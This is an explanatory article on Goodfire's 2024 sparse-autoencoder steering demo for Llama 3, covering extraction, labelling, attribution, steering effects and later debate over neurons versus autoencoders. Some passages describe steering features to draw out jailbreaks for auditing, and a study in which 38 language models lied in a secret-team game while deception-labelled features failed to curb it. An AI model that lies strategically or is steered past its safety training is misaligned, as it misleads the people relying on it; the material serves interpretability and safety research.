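# "Understanding and Steering Llama 3": Goodfire's first release of feature steering with sparse autoencoders

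## What Goodfire released, and the ideas it rests on

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* is a research post of 25 September 2024 by Thomas McGrath, Daniel Balsam, Myra Deng and Eric Ho. Goodfire published it alongside a public demo, a desktop interface for chatting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This model is the conversational version of an eight-billion-parameter language model that Meta had released for download. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, broke the language model's internal state into components with short English labels. Visitors could see which components had contributed to an answer, turn them up or down, and see how the answer changed.

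Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network computes internally. According to Contrary Research, an investor-run research site, Ho, Balsam and McGrath founded the company in June 2024, about three months before the preview came out. McGrath, the chief scientist, conceived and led the research.

### What a visitor could do

After the user chatted with the model and it replied, the interface listed the features (the labelled components) that Goodfire estimated had contributed most to the output. Anthropic's model Claude had written the labels. The user could then set a feature to any value between the highest Goodfire had recorded for it and the negative of that value. Users could also combine changes, as Goodfire did in its showpiece, "Conscious Llama", which used several features to make the model discuss consciousness at length. The unmodified Llama does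 not do this. Ho later described "Conscious Llama" in Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, with a screenshot of one reply.

Goodfire removed many features related to harmful content from the public release, and it filtered what users typed and what the model returned. Safety researchers could write in to request the missing features. Goodfire may have removed a large share of the total. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Goodfire removed about 30 per cent of the features from its next autoencoder, which was for a model of the same size, although that figure includes "dead" features, which almost never become active. Most of the harmful features in that later autoencoder concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which it had picked up from the chat logs in its training data. Goodfire also thought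 that steering a model into bad behaviour could be useful for auditing, on which it had worked with Haize Labs, a company that attacks AI systems to find their faults. It expected auditors to turn features up or down to draw out jailbreaks, the outputs that a model's safety training ought to prevent.

Goodfire built a chat product because it believed that people understand a technology's strengths and weaknesses only by using it. Researchers had mostly presented interpretability work in papers or through feature browsers, which are websites where a reader looks up one feature at a time. Neuronpedia, a large public feature browser, has a page for each feature of an autoencoder that Goodfire released later. Each page shows the features most similar to that one and its activity on 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. These pages are more useful for learning which texts activate a feature than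 for learning how changing the feature affects a conversation, though Neuronpedia now has a steering tool too.

Goodfire also had a methodological reason for releasing a demo. An earlier copy of *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, which carries only McGrath's name (McGrath, 2024), reviews the usual numerical scores for autoencoders and finds each of them noisy, computationally demanding, or only loosely related to whether the features make sense. McGrath wrote that the true evaluation is what the technology makes possible, so Goodfire made the preview public. When it announced the demo on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, Goodfire added that building for real users had improved the autoencoder. This is a fair argument for a demo, but the release provides little evidence about steering beyond what a visitor could gather by trying it. Goodfire reported no success rate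 for its interventions and no measure of their side effects.

### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers. At each layer, it represents a token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, called the token's *activation* at that layer. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model uses it to assign a probability to each possible next token. Goodfire worked on the residual stream at layer 19, a little past the middle.

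Reading the 4,096 numbers one at a time reveals very little. Goodfire's approach rests on two assumptions set out in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The first is that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. If some direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge, then the length of the activation along it measures how strongly the bridge is represented at that point in the text. The second is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but for enormously more that are nearly so. Because the angles are not exact, the concepts interfere with one another a little.

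If that is right, an activation is a blend of a few concepts out of a very long list, and the task is to recover the list. A *sparse autoencoder* attempts this. It is a small network with one hidden layer, usually far wider than the activation itself. From an activation $x$, the first half of the network (the encoder) computes a value for every hidden unit. The second half (the decoder) then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

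$$\hat{x} = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_F d_F$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of hidden unit $i$, $d_i$ is its *decoder direction*, $b$ is a fixed offset and $F$ is the number of units. Training rewards a rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ that is close to $x$ and penalises large values of $f_i$, so that nearly all the $f_i$ are zero on any one token. Nobody gives the autoencoder a list of concepts, so people must work out afterwards what, if anything, each unit means from the texts that activate it.

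Each hidden unit in the autoencoder is called a *feature*, but Goodfire also defined features as the internal concepts that a model uses to generate its output. Finding a unit in the autoencoder doesn't establish that it matches anything Llama uses, so that claim needs separate evidence.

*Feature steering* is one source of such evidence, and it follows from the sum above. Someone sets $f_i$ by hand while the model is running, which shifts the activation along $d_i$, and the remaining layers compute from the altered vector. Prompting changes the text the model reads and fine-tuning changes its weights, while steering changes only the intermediate state. If a feature is labeled "pirate speech" and raising it makes the model talk like a pirate, that is evidence for the label that reading examples alone could not provide.

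### Claude 3 Sonnet as the precedent

Anthropic had run this kind of test on a commercial model four months before Goodfire's release. Its researchers had earlier extracted features from a one-layer toy transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a model of realistic size. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. Many features responded to the same concept across languages, and some also responded to images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text.

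Templeton and colleagues used these features to steer the model. When they fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. With a feature for errors in code set to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a correct Python function. With the same feature at minus five times its maximum, the model was given a function with a misspelled variable and produced the output the function would have returned without the mistake. Raising a feature for addition made the model give 3 as the result of a function multiplying 1 by 2, and describe the function as adding its inputs.

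These cases support the labels the researchers gave the features. The researchers had labelled each feature based on the texts in which it was active. When they then switched on some features that had been inactive, the model's behaviour still matched the labels. This match would be unlikely if the labels only described coincidences in the training text.

Templeton and colleagues listed many of the work's considerable limits. They had chosen the features they examined most closely because the meanings were plain, and they warned against taking them as typical. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the features may miss as much as a third of it. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 per cent of the features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers also had no rigorous way to judge whether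 the features faithfully captured the model's computation. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders could not repeat the work on its internals. Goodfire's contribution was to apply much the same kind of autoencoder, with training settings borrowed largely from Anthropic, to a model anyone could download, and to give the public the controls.

### Where the superposition hypothesis stands

Goodfire acknowledged in 2024 that superposition was still largely an intuition, with limited evidence outside toy models, although it thought the success of sparse autoencoders lent some support. Two years later, the strongest attack on the idea came from inside the company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay presented as a working hypothesis, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the founding evidence. Much of that evidence concerned neurons, the individual units of a network's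 own layers, that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in an early image-recognition model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised coverage in MIT Technology Review. If most neurons turn out to have one main job, researchers don't need a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle them.

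In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including McGrath, reported measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open Chinese language model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of its neuron activations on each pass raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. By contrast, Templeton and colleagues had found that randomly chosen neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet were much harder to interpret than randomly chosen features. The two teams used different models and very different tools, so their results do not contradict each other outright. Cammarata's essay has had a mixed reception outside the company. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton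 of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models.

For the 2024 preview, the dispute mainly affects what a feature is taken to be. If Cammarata is right, the autoencoder's units stand in for parts of the network that researchers could have read directly. Steering depends less on the dispute, because anyone can check whether adding a given direction changes the output, whatever theory led to that direction.

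### Reception and later history

The early response was limited but positive. One commenter on Goodfire's *[Linkpost] Play with SAEs on Llama 3*, the LessWrong announcement, had tried the preview and praised the range of concepts, the clarity of the labels and the effectiveness of the features, "as long as you don't turn them up too much". They also looked forward to a version with sensors and alarms on chosen features. Another suggestion in the comments was to use the tool to see which features a jailbreak activates. These are first impressions from people already keen on the idea, and they include no measurements.

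However, the caveat about strength held up. Three months later, McGrath and colleagues asked the larger Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. The model adopted the style at a strength of about 0.5. At 0.6 it got the galaxy's size wrong, and by 1 it got many facts wrong and expressed some of them in knots.

In Ho's post of 20 November 2024, Goodfire argued that steering can produce behaviour that prompting cannot. On 23 December it opened Ember, a programming interface that let customers steer Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, and named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs among the early users. Goodfire released the autoencoder weights on 10 January 2025 with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The release covered those two models but not the Llama 3 of the preview, so the features researchers can download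 are successors to the ones visitors tried in September 2024. In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to the original post that the demo and the interface were deprecated, without giving a reason. A month later, in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Don’t Fight Backprop* (2026), Balsam and McGrath described a shift in their research from sparse autoencoders to the geometry of a model's internal representations. Goodfire's current product is Silico. *Build AI models the way you write software* describes it as a platform for inspecting, debugging and reshaping models, with an AI agent that plans and runs the experiments.

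## How the features were extracted and labelled

Every control in the preview came from one sparse autoencoder, which Goodfire trained on the residual stream of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at layer 19. For each token, the encoder takes the activation $x$ and computes a value for every feature:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

The matrix $W_{enc}$ has one row of weights per feature, $b_{enc}$ holds one offset per feature, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature is active on a token only if its weighted sum plus its offset comes out above zero. The decoder's weighted sum, in matrix form, is:

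$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec}$$

The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the decoder directions. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make this loss small:

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second is the L1 norm of $h$, which equals the sum of the feature values because none of them is negative. Raising $\beta$ leaves fewer features active but makes the rebuilt vector less accurate.

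Goodfire tuned $\beta$ and took its other settings from an April 2024 Anthropic update. Two newer designs, TopK and JumpReLU, already did better on some measures. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the most active features on each token, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its activation exceeds a learned threshold. Goodfire used neither because both seemed to produce some features that were active on a very large share of tokens, and such features are unlikely to represent anything specific. McGrath describes this as a concern that Goodfire had no time to investigate before the release.

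### Measuring the autoencoder

Goodfire tracked two main scores. One was L0, the average number of features with a value above zero on each token. Researchers commonly believe that a lower L0 means more readable features, but McGrath had not found this to be especially true below an L0 of about 100. L0 also counts a feature with a negligible value the same as one with a large value. A few months later, McGrath and colleagues reported that autoencoders with fewer features and a lower L0 than usual were better for steering, while those with more features were probably better for classifying text.

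The other score, fidelity, measures how much the model's predictions suffer when the rebuilt activation replaces the real one. Goodfire defines it with three values of the model's log-loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next:

$$\mathrm{fidelity} = \frac{l_{SAE} - l}{l_{ablated} - l}$$

Here $l$ is the loss of the intact model, $l_{SAE}$ is the loss with the autoencoder inserted, and $l_{ablated}$ is the loss with the autoencoder's output set to zero. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 10, fidelity is 0.2 divided by 8, or 0.025. A perfect autoencoder would leave the loss at 2.0 and score 0, which is odd because Goodfire describes fidelity as the degree to which the autoencoder captures what matters. Goodfire probably meant one minus this fraction, which is 0.975 in the example.

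Even 0.975 would be less impressive than it looks. At layer 19 the residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, so setting it to zero ruins the predictions and makes almost any autoencoder look good by comparison. A small rise in loss can also mean a large drop in ability. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading autoencoder of the time at a single layer made a model's predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. McGrath makes a similar point and concludes that only costly benchmarking could show how much of Llama's ability the autoencoder accounted for. Goodfire found fidelity most useful for catching errors in the training code. The drop in ability did not affect users' conversations in the preview, because Goodfire added the part that the autoencoder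 had missed back into the activation.

Goodfire also plotted how often each feature was active. In its experience, the plot for a good autoencoder has a single peak at around one token in a thousand. Features far rarer than that were often dead or responded very poorly to steering.

Goodfire calls the preview's autoencoder state of the art, but the post does not give its width, L0 or fidelity, so readers cannot check the description. The nearest available figures are for its successor, the Llama 3.1 8B autoencoder, which reads the same layer. Goodfire's download page lists an L0 of 91 for that autoencoder, and *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a study of lying by language models, reports about 65,000 labelled features in it. These figures imply that an average feature was active on roughly 1.4 tokens in a thousand, close to the peak that Goodfire looked for.

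### Why chat logs worked better

To produce training data, Goodfire ran text through Llama, stored the activation for each token and shuffled the stored activations. It tried several kinds of text and settled on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Ordinary web text also produced interesting features, but they did not transfer as well to chat. Mixtures of conversations, instructions and web text produced the widest range of features, many of them readable, but far more of the features were dead or very rare, and the rest seemed much less suitable for steering.

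McGrath conjectures that features that shape a whole reply, such as one for answering in a certain style, may be active mainly on the special tokens that mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. An autoencoder trained on web text gets no examples of these tokens. This cannot fully explain the results, because the mixed data also contained conversations. For the mixtures, McGrath suggests that features become readable before they become steerable. A feature is readable if it is active in the right places, which depends on the encoder, while steering depends on the decoder direction, which may take longer to learn. If the same amount of text covers more subjects, each feature gets fewer examples and may become readable but not steerable.

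If that is right, mixed data should work as well as chat data once there is enough of it. Goodfire expected this but reported no test, and it trained the Llama 3.1 8B autoencoder on LMSYS-Chat-1M again. McGrath calls the evidence about steering a "qualitative impression", and Goodfire did not report how many features worked with each kind of data.

Many of the harmful features that Goodfire withheld also came from the chat logs. McGrath and colleagues report that Goodfire removed about 3.5 per cent of features from the Llama 3.3 70B autoencoder and about 30 per cent from the Llama 3.1 8B one. These figures include dead features, so they are upper limits on the share that was harmful, and the gap between them may have little to do with the features' content.

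### How Claude wrote the labels

For each feature that was not dead, Goodfire collected passages from the whole range of activation levels, usually consisting of the token on which the feature was active and the text before it. A feature whose strongest examples all mention pirates might respond more weakly to ships of any kind, and a label based only on the strongest examples would leave out the ships. Goodfire then asked Claude what the passages had in common and used the answer as the label.

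To score a label, Goodfire tested whether it was enough to distinguish a passage that activates the feature from a "distractor" that does not. Guessing would be right half the time, and even a vague label may be enough, because two random passages usually differ in many ways. Goodfire therefore added a harder test. It found the ten features with the most similar labels, then gave a language model the label, one passage that activates the feature and three distractors. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Goodfire repeated this test ten times per feature. It published the results as a chart, without stating a score in the text, and concluded that the labels could distinguish even similar features.

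McGrath admits that the method struggles with many of the most influential features. These are often active on special tokens, on punctuation or at turning points in a reply, and Claude tends to label them as if they were about the token itself. For example, a feature active on the marker that opens a reply might represent a decision about tone, but its label would mention only the marker. This is awkward because Goodfire had chosen chat data partly to capture features on those tokens. McGrath suggests basing labels on what happens when someone raises a feature or switches it off, and perhaps having AI agents propose and test explanations. In early experiments, repeated refinement had improved the labels substantially.

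### Does a label say what a feature does?

Both of Goodfire's tests check where a feature is active, but someone steering the model wants to know what changing the feature will do. The 70B autoencoder had many features for slightly different types of behaviour, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that they had not checked whether these features had distinct effects.

A good score may not even show that a feature reflects something the model has learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random, and they want researchers to test findings against explicit alternatives. Goodfire could check its labels by running the same pipeline on an untrained copy of Llama and comparing the scores, but the post reports no such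 baseline.

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested the labels by steering. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret teams, and wrote a transcript in which the model is the hidden leader of the Slugs. It wins at once if the other players elect it, but they demand to know whether it is a Snail or a Slug. The rules forbid lying, though a newly elected president can forgive it. All 38 models they tested in versions of this game lied at least once.

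The researchers ran the steering experiment on Llama 3.3 70B using Goodfire's dashboard. They picked more than 100 features by hand, including ones with labels about deception, dishonesty, scheming and identity, and set them to −1 and +1, the ends of the scale. Turning the deception features all the way down did not make the model tell the truth. It lied when the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to either end. Steering sometimes changed the wording of the lie and sometimes made the output incoherent, and identity features produced loops such as "I am". As a comparison, the researchers turned down a feature for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning them.

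DeLeeuw and colleagues offer two explanations. The automatic labels may be inaccurate, or strategic lying may arise from computation spread so widely that no single feature captures it. Their work on another model, Google's Gemma 2, gives some support to the first. Features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" mostly stayed inactive while that model lied, and only one, about secrecy, was reliably active. A third possibility is that a feature is correctly labelled because it is active on passages about deception, but plays no part when the model itself deceives, since the model may process stories about liars differently from how it produces lies.

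The experiment is small, and its title claims more than the results support by calling current safety tools "blind". The researchers had no budget for computing, ran few trials and lost some of their records. The prompt told the model to play "ruthlessly to win", which made it harder to get the model to be honest than to stop it mentioning bananas. Turning three features down together occasionally stopped the lying, but it also made the replies much less coherent. The researchers concede that some of the broken replies may have come from removing something the model needs both to lie and to play the game. Still, the result is a good reason not to expect a model to become honest when a feature with "deception" in its label is turned down.

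### Whether anyone needs the autoencoder

Cammarata's essay challenges the more basic assumption that an autoencoder is needed. Each layer of a transformer contains thousands of neurons, and each adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. This vector resembles a feature's decoder direction, except that the model learned it during its own training. Interpretable neurons could therefore supply steering directions as well as labels.

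In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons it studied. Cammarata attributes the increase to better tools and newer models, but the higher figure also depends on a broad definition of a single job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this *recursive generalization* and considers it orderly. Someone else might count two or three meanings, and Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on the threshold.

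If the superposition hypothesis is right, squeezing a layer into fewer neurons should make those neurons hard to read. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, 高 (2026) writes that Cammarata cut a layer of an early image model from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it from scratch. All ten were readable, but each responded to a wider range of patterns. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had detected curves at different angles. 高 also reports that features from a sparse autoencoder responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, although the tool is meant to produce narrower features.

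Tigges and colleagues later tested more than whether descriptions match passages. They replaced a neuron's activity with values that a model had predicted from the neuron's written description, and this reversed 73 per cent of the restorable damage caused by switching the neuron off. They accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

Critics have focused on how far these measurements extend. Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or "experts", and they left alone one expert that handles every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai applied the same limit, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss, to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of the total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in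 the largest, while the count rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons is readable, there are too many for anyone to read. An autoencoder that describes a token with 91 features gives a much shorter list, but that figure covers one layer of a different model, and no loss is stated for it.

Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used and wants tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unfamiliar situations, and descriptions that hold for ordinary text may fail there. The objection applies equally to the 2024 preview's labels, which Claude wrote from examples of ordinary chat.

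Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, Goodfire's autoencoder could still help separate concepts, because Goodfire applied it to the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress concepts in the residual stream but not in their neurons, partly because compression everywhere would create too much interference.

For steering, though, untangling it may be unnecessary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that the vectors neurons add to the residual stream steer open models about as well as trained methods do, although neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. Neurons can also be hard to label. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct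 that promotes the word "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention John.

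## How a feature is chosen and changed

### The intervention

Goodfire wrote the activation as the rebuilt vector plus an error term $\varepsilon$, the part that the autoencoder misses:

$$x = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec} + \varepsilon$$

To steer, the program replaces the feature values $h$ with an edited list $\tilde{h}$, keeps $\varepsilon$ as it was, and computes a new activation:

$$\tilde{x} = W_{dec}\,\tilde{h} + b_{dec} + \varepsilon$$

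The layers after layer 19 then carry on from $\tilde{x}$. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the offset and the error. If only feature $i$ has changed, a single decoder direction remains:

$$\tilde{x} - x = (\tilde{h}_i - h_i)\,d_i$$

Steering a feature therefore adds its decoder direction, multiplied by the change in the feature's value, to the residual stream. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and the feature's direction was (0.6, 0.8). Moving the feature from 0.5 to 4 would add 3.5 times that direction, or (2.1, 2.8). On a token where the feature was already at 4, the same setting would add nothing. If the user changes no features, $\tilde{x}$ equals $x$ and the model behaves exactly like the unmodified Llama.

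The preview let users set each feature anywhere from $-h_{max}$ to $h_{max}$, where $h_{max}$ is the feature's highest value in the passages Goodfire collected for labelling. The encoder never outputs a negative value, but the decoder can multiply a direction by any number. Setting a feature to zero removes only what it currently contributes, which is nothing on a token where it is inactive. A negative value pushes the activation the opposite way even there, and can offset similar content from other features. In the example, if $h_{max}$ is 4, setting the feature to zero subtracts (0.3, 0.4), while setting it to −4 subtracts (2.7, 3.6). Goodfire calls this "blocking" the feature. Labels are based on where a feature is active, so they offer less guidance about the effects of negative values, which never occurred in the autoencoder's training.

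### Choosing which features to show

An autoencoder with tens of thousands of features needs some way of picking out the few that matter for a given reply. Goodfire did this by attribution. It started from the token the model had produced and calculated:

$$\mathcal{L}_{attrib} = \pi(\tau_t) - \bar{\pi}$$

Here $\pi(\tau_t)$ is the token's logit, the raw score a model gives a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the mean logit over the vocabulary. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient of this quantity with respect to every feature at every token position. Each gradient estimates how much the quantity would rise if that feature rose by one unit at that position. Switching the features off one at a time would be more direct but would require a separate run of the model for each.

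The more obvious choice would be the log-probability of the token, which training also uses:

$$\log p(\tau_t) = \pi(\tau_t) - \log \sum_v e^{\pi(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A feature can increase this quantity by raising the chosen token's logit or by lowering the logits of other tokens. If the model has just written "Paris", the list could include both a feature that promotes "Paris" and one that suppresses "Lyon". Goodfire found this mixture confusing.

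Using the logit alone would give a feature credit for raising the chosen token even if it added 1 to every token's logit, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the mean logit removes that credit. The result still depends very little on any one competing token, because Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and lowering one token's logit hardly changes the mean. Goodfire also tried the difference between the logits of two particular tokens, which gave interesting results but made the interface more complicated.

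The calculation produces a table of gradients with a row for each token position and a column for each feature. Goodfire added up each column and showed users the features with the highest totals. Taking the largest gradient in each column, or showing positions separately, was much less reliable at finding features worth changing.

The sum of a feature's gradients across positions is the right quantity because the user changes the feature at every position at once. As an illustration, suppose a feature has gradients of 0.2, −0.05 and 0.4 at three positions, and a user raises it by 2 at all of them. If the gradients stay roughly constant, the logit rises, relative to the mean, by about 2 × (0.2 − 0.05 + 0.4) = 1.1. A feature with gradients of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.3 has the same maximum, but raising it by 2 would lower the logit by about 0.4. This first-order estimate is only good for small changes,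 though, and the preview's controls allowed large ones.

Goodfire did not report how often the listed features worked, but Shu, Wu and colleagues tested a similar method in *Beyond Input Activations* (2025). They multiplied each gradient by the feature's current value, which estimates what the feature contributed rather than what raising it would do. They then took reading-comprehension questions that Google's Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly and switched off ten features. The share of exactly correct answers fell to 51 per cent when they chose the features by this method, but only to 92 per cent when they chose the ten most active features.

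Steering was much harder. Shu and colleagues replaced the top ten features with ten from a different question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer that question instead. It did so 8 per cent of the time when they selected features by gradient, and 4.6 per cent when they selected by activity. Gradients are clearly better at finding the features an answer depends on, but changing those features seldom produces a particular new answer.

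### Uneven effects and echo features

Goodfire noticed that some features changed the output reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It conjectured that the model may spread a concept over several layers, which is called cross-layer superposition. An autoencoder at layer 19 would then capture only the part the model has written by that point. Later layers would add the rest after the intervention, so the user may have changed only a small part of the concept.

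This remains a conjecture. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses evidence from crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but read many layers together. Some features found with crosscoders are present in most layers, but their directions drift from one layer to the next. That is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but also with a concept that forms early and that later layers only amplify.

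The best layer for steering a feature can differ from the layer where it was found, according to *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025). In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found the same with Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire had trained it on layer 50, but adding its directions at layer 33 worked better. Steering at several layers does not easily solve the problem, because features for the same concept often point in different directions at different layers, so the changes can interfere with one another (*CircuitSteer*, 2026).

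Goodfire also found "echo" features, which seem to be active on similar inputs. It attributes them to the L1 penalty in the training loss. Two features with a value of ½ add as much to this penalty as one feature with a value of 1, so the penalty doesn't discourage duplicates. Goodfire suggests a penalty that raises each value to a power below 1. With square roots, for example, the two features would add about 1.41, while the single feature would still add 1.

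A user who finds one feature to steer with may overlook others that point in nearly the same direction. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) studied methods that rank features by how differently they behave on examples of wanted and unwanted text. Some low-ranked features pointed in nearly the same direction as ones near the top. The researchers replaced some of the selected features with these neighbours, keeping the total number fixed. With one ranking method, this raised the success rate at making Llama-2-7B's output less toxic from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent. Most of the other gains were below two percentage points. Adding more features helped only up to a point, and sometimes made steering worse.

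Goodfire found that raising a single feature was normally enough to induce a behaviour, but suppressing a behaviour often required setting several features to negative values. It proposed that this might be due to self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for what an intervention removes. McGrath had led the work that described this effect, *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which found that when one of a language model's attention layers (which move information between tokens) was switched off, another compensated. Later layers might restore a single suppressed feature in this way, but might amplify a single raised one.

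*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes one mechanism for self-repair that requires no special response to damage. One component adds to a token's logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 70 per cent of that amount. Removing the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 30 per cent of what the first component had added.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found the same pattern in four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model in Goodfire's preview. When the models judged whether statements were true, one or two neurons in each carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers gradually weakened those neurons' signal and measured 81 later components. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights, most of which had already opposed the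 verdict before the intervention.

This makes self-repair a less convincing explanation for Goodfire's asymmetry, because compensation that scales with the change should oppose an increase as much as a decrease. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons and similar components rather than autoencoder features, and they did not strengthen the signal beyond its natural level.

The preview's limit on feature values might partly explain why suppressing a behaviour is harder than inducing it. Suppose three features have the same direction and share a concept equally, each with a highest recorded value of ⅓, and a total of ⅓ is enough to produce the behaviour. Raising one feature from zero to its maximum induces the behaviour. But when all three are fully active, setting one to −⅓, the lowest value allowed, still leaves a total of ⅓, so the behaviour continues until the user lowers a second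 feature. The limit would therefore make suppression harder even if the model did nothing to repair the change. Goodfire could have tested this explanation by allowing larger negative values, but it reported no such test.

Models also sometimes counteract an increase in a feature in the text of their replies. McKenzie and colleagues asked models to explain everyday subjects while raising an unrelated feature. In 3.8 per cent of replies, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer while still being steered. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B, steered at layer 19 with Goodfire's autoencoder, was below 1 per cent. None of 7,892 unsteered replies contained such a restart. An unsteered copy given the off-topic opening corrected itself even more often, so the model may largely be reacting to its own text.

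### How far to turn a feature

In the pirate-speech test on Llama 3.3 70B, a few touches of pirate speech appeared at a steering strength of 0.4, and the style took over at about 0.5. The first factual error appeared at 0.6, and at 1.4 every factual claim about the galaxy was wrong. McGrath and colleagues also had Claude score each reply from 0 to 100 for being both coherent and pirate-like. The score jumped at about 0.5 and was still high at 1.4, despite the factual errors.

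The judge's instructions did not include checking facts, so it could not detect the damage. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest scoring accuracy separately. They do not know how steering a style damages factual recall. The useful range in this example is narrow, from about 0.5 to somewhere around 0.6, and anyone relying on the judge's score would have gone well past it.

The right strength also differs between features. McKenzie and colleagues had to calibrate each feature separately, because a strength that turned some replies into gibberish had too little effect with other features. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the strength from the autoencoder's weights alone. For each feature, they found the lowest strength that raised a model's refusal rate on a set of safety-related prompts by at least ten percentage points. Features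 whose decoder directions had close neighbours tended to need less strength. Their explanation is that pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbours, which may promote the same behaviour. The relationship was weak in Llama 3.1 8B, with a rank correlation of −0.27 at best over 300 features, so it could help someone decide which features to try first but not what strength to use.

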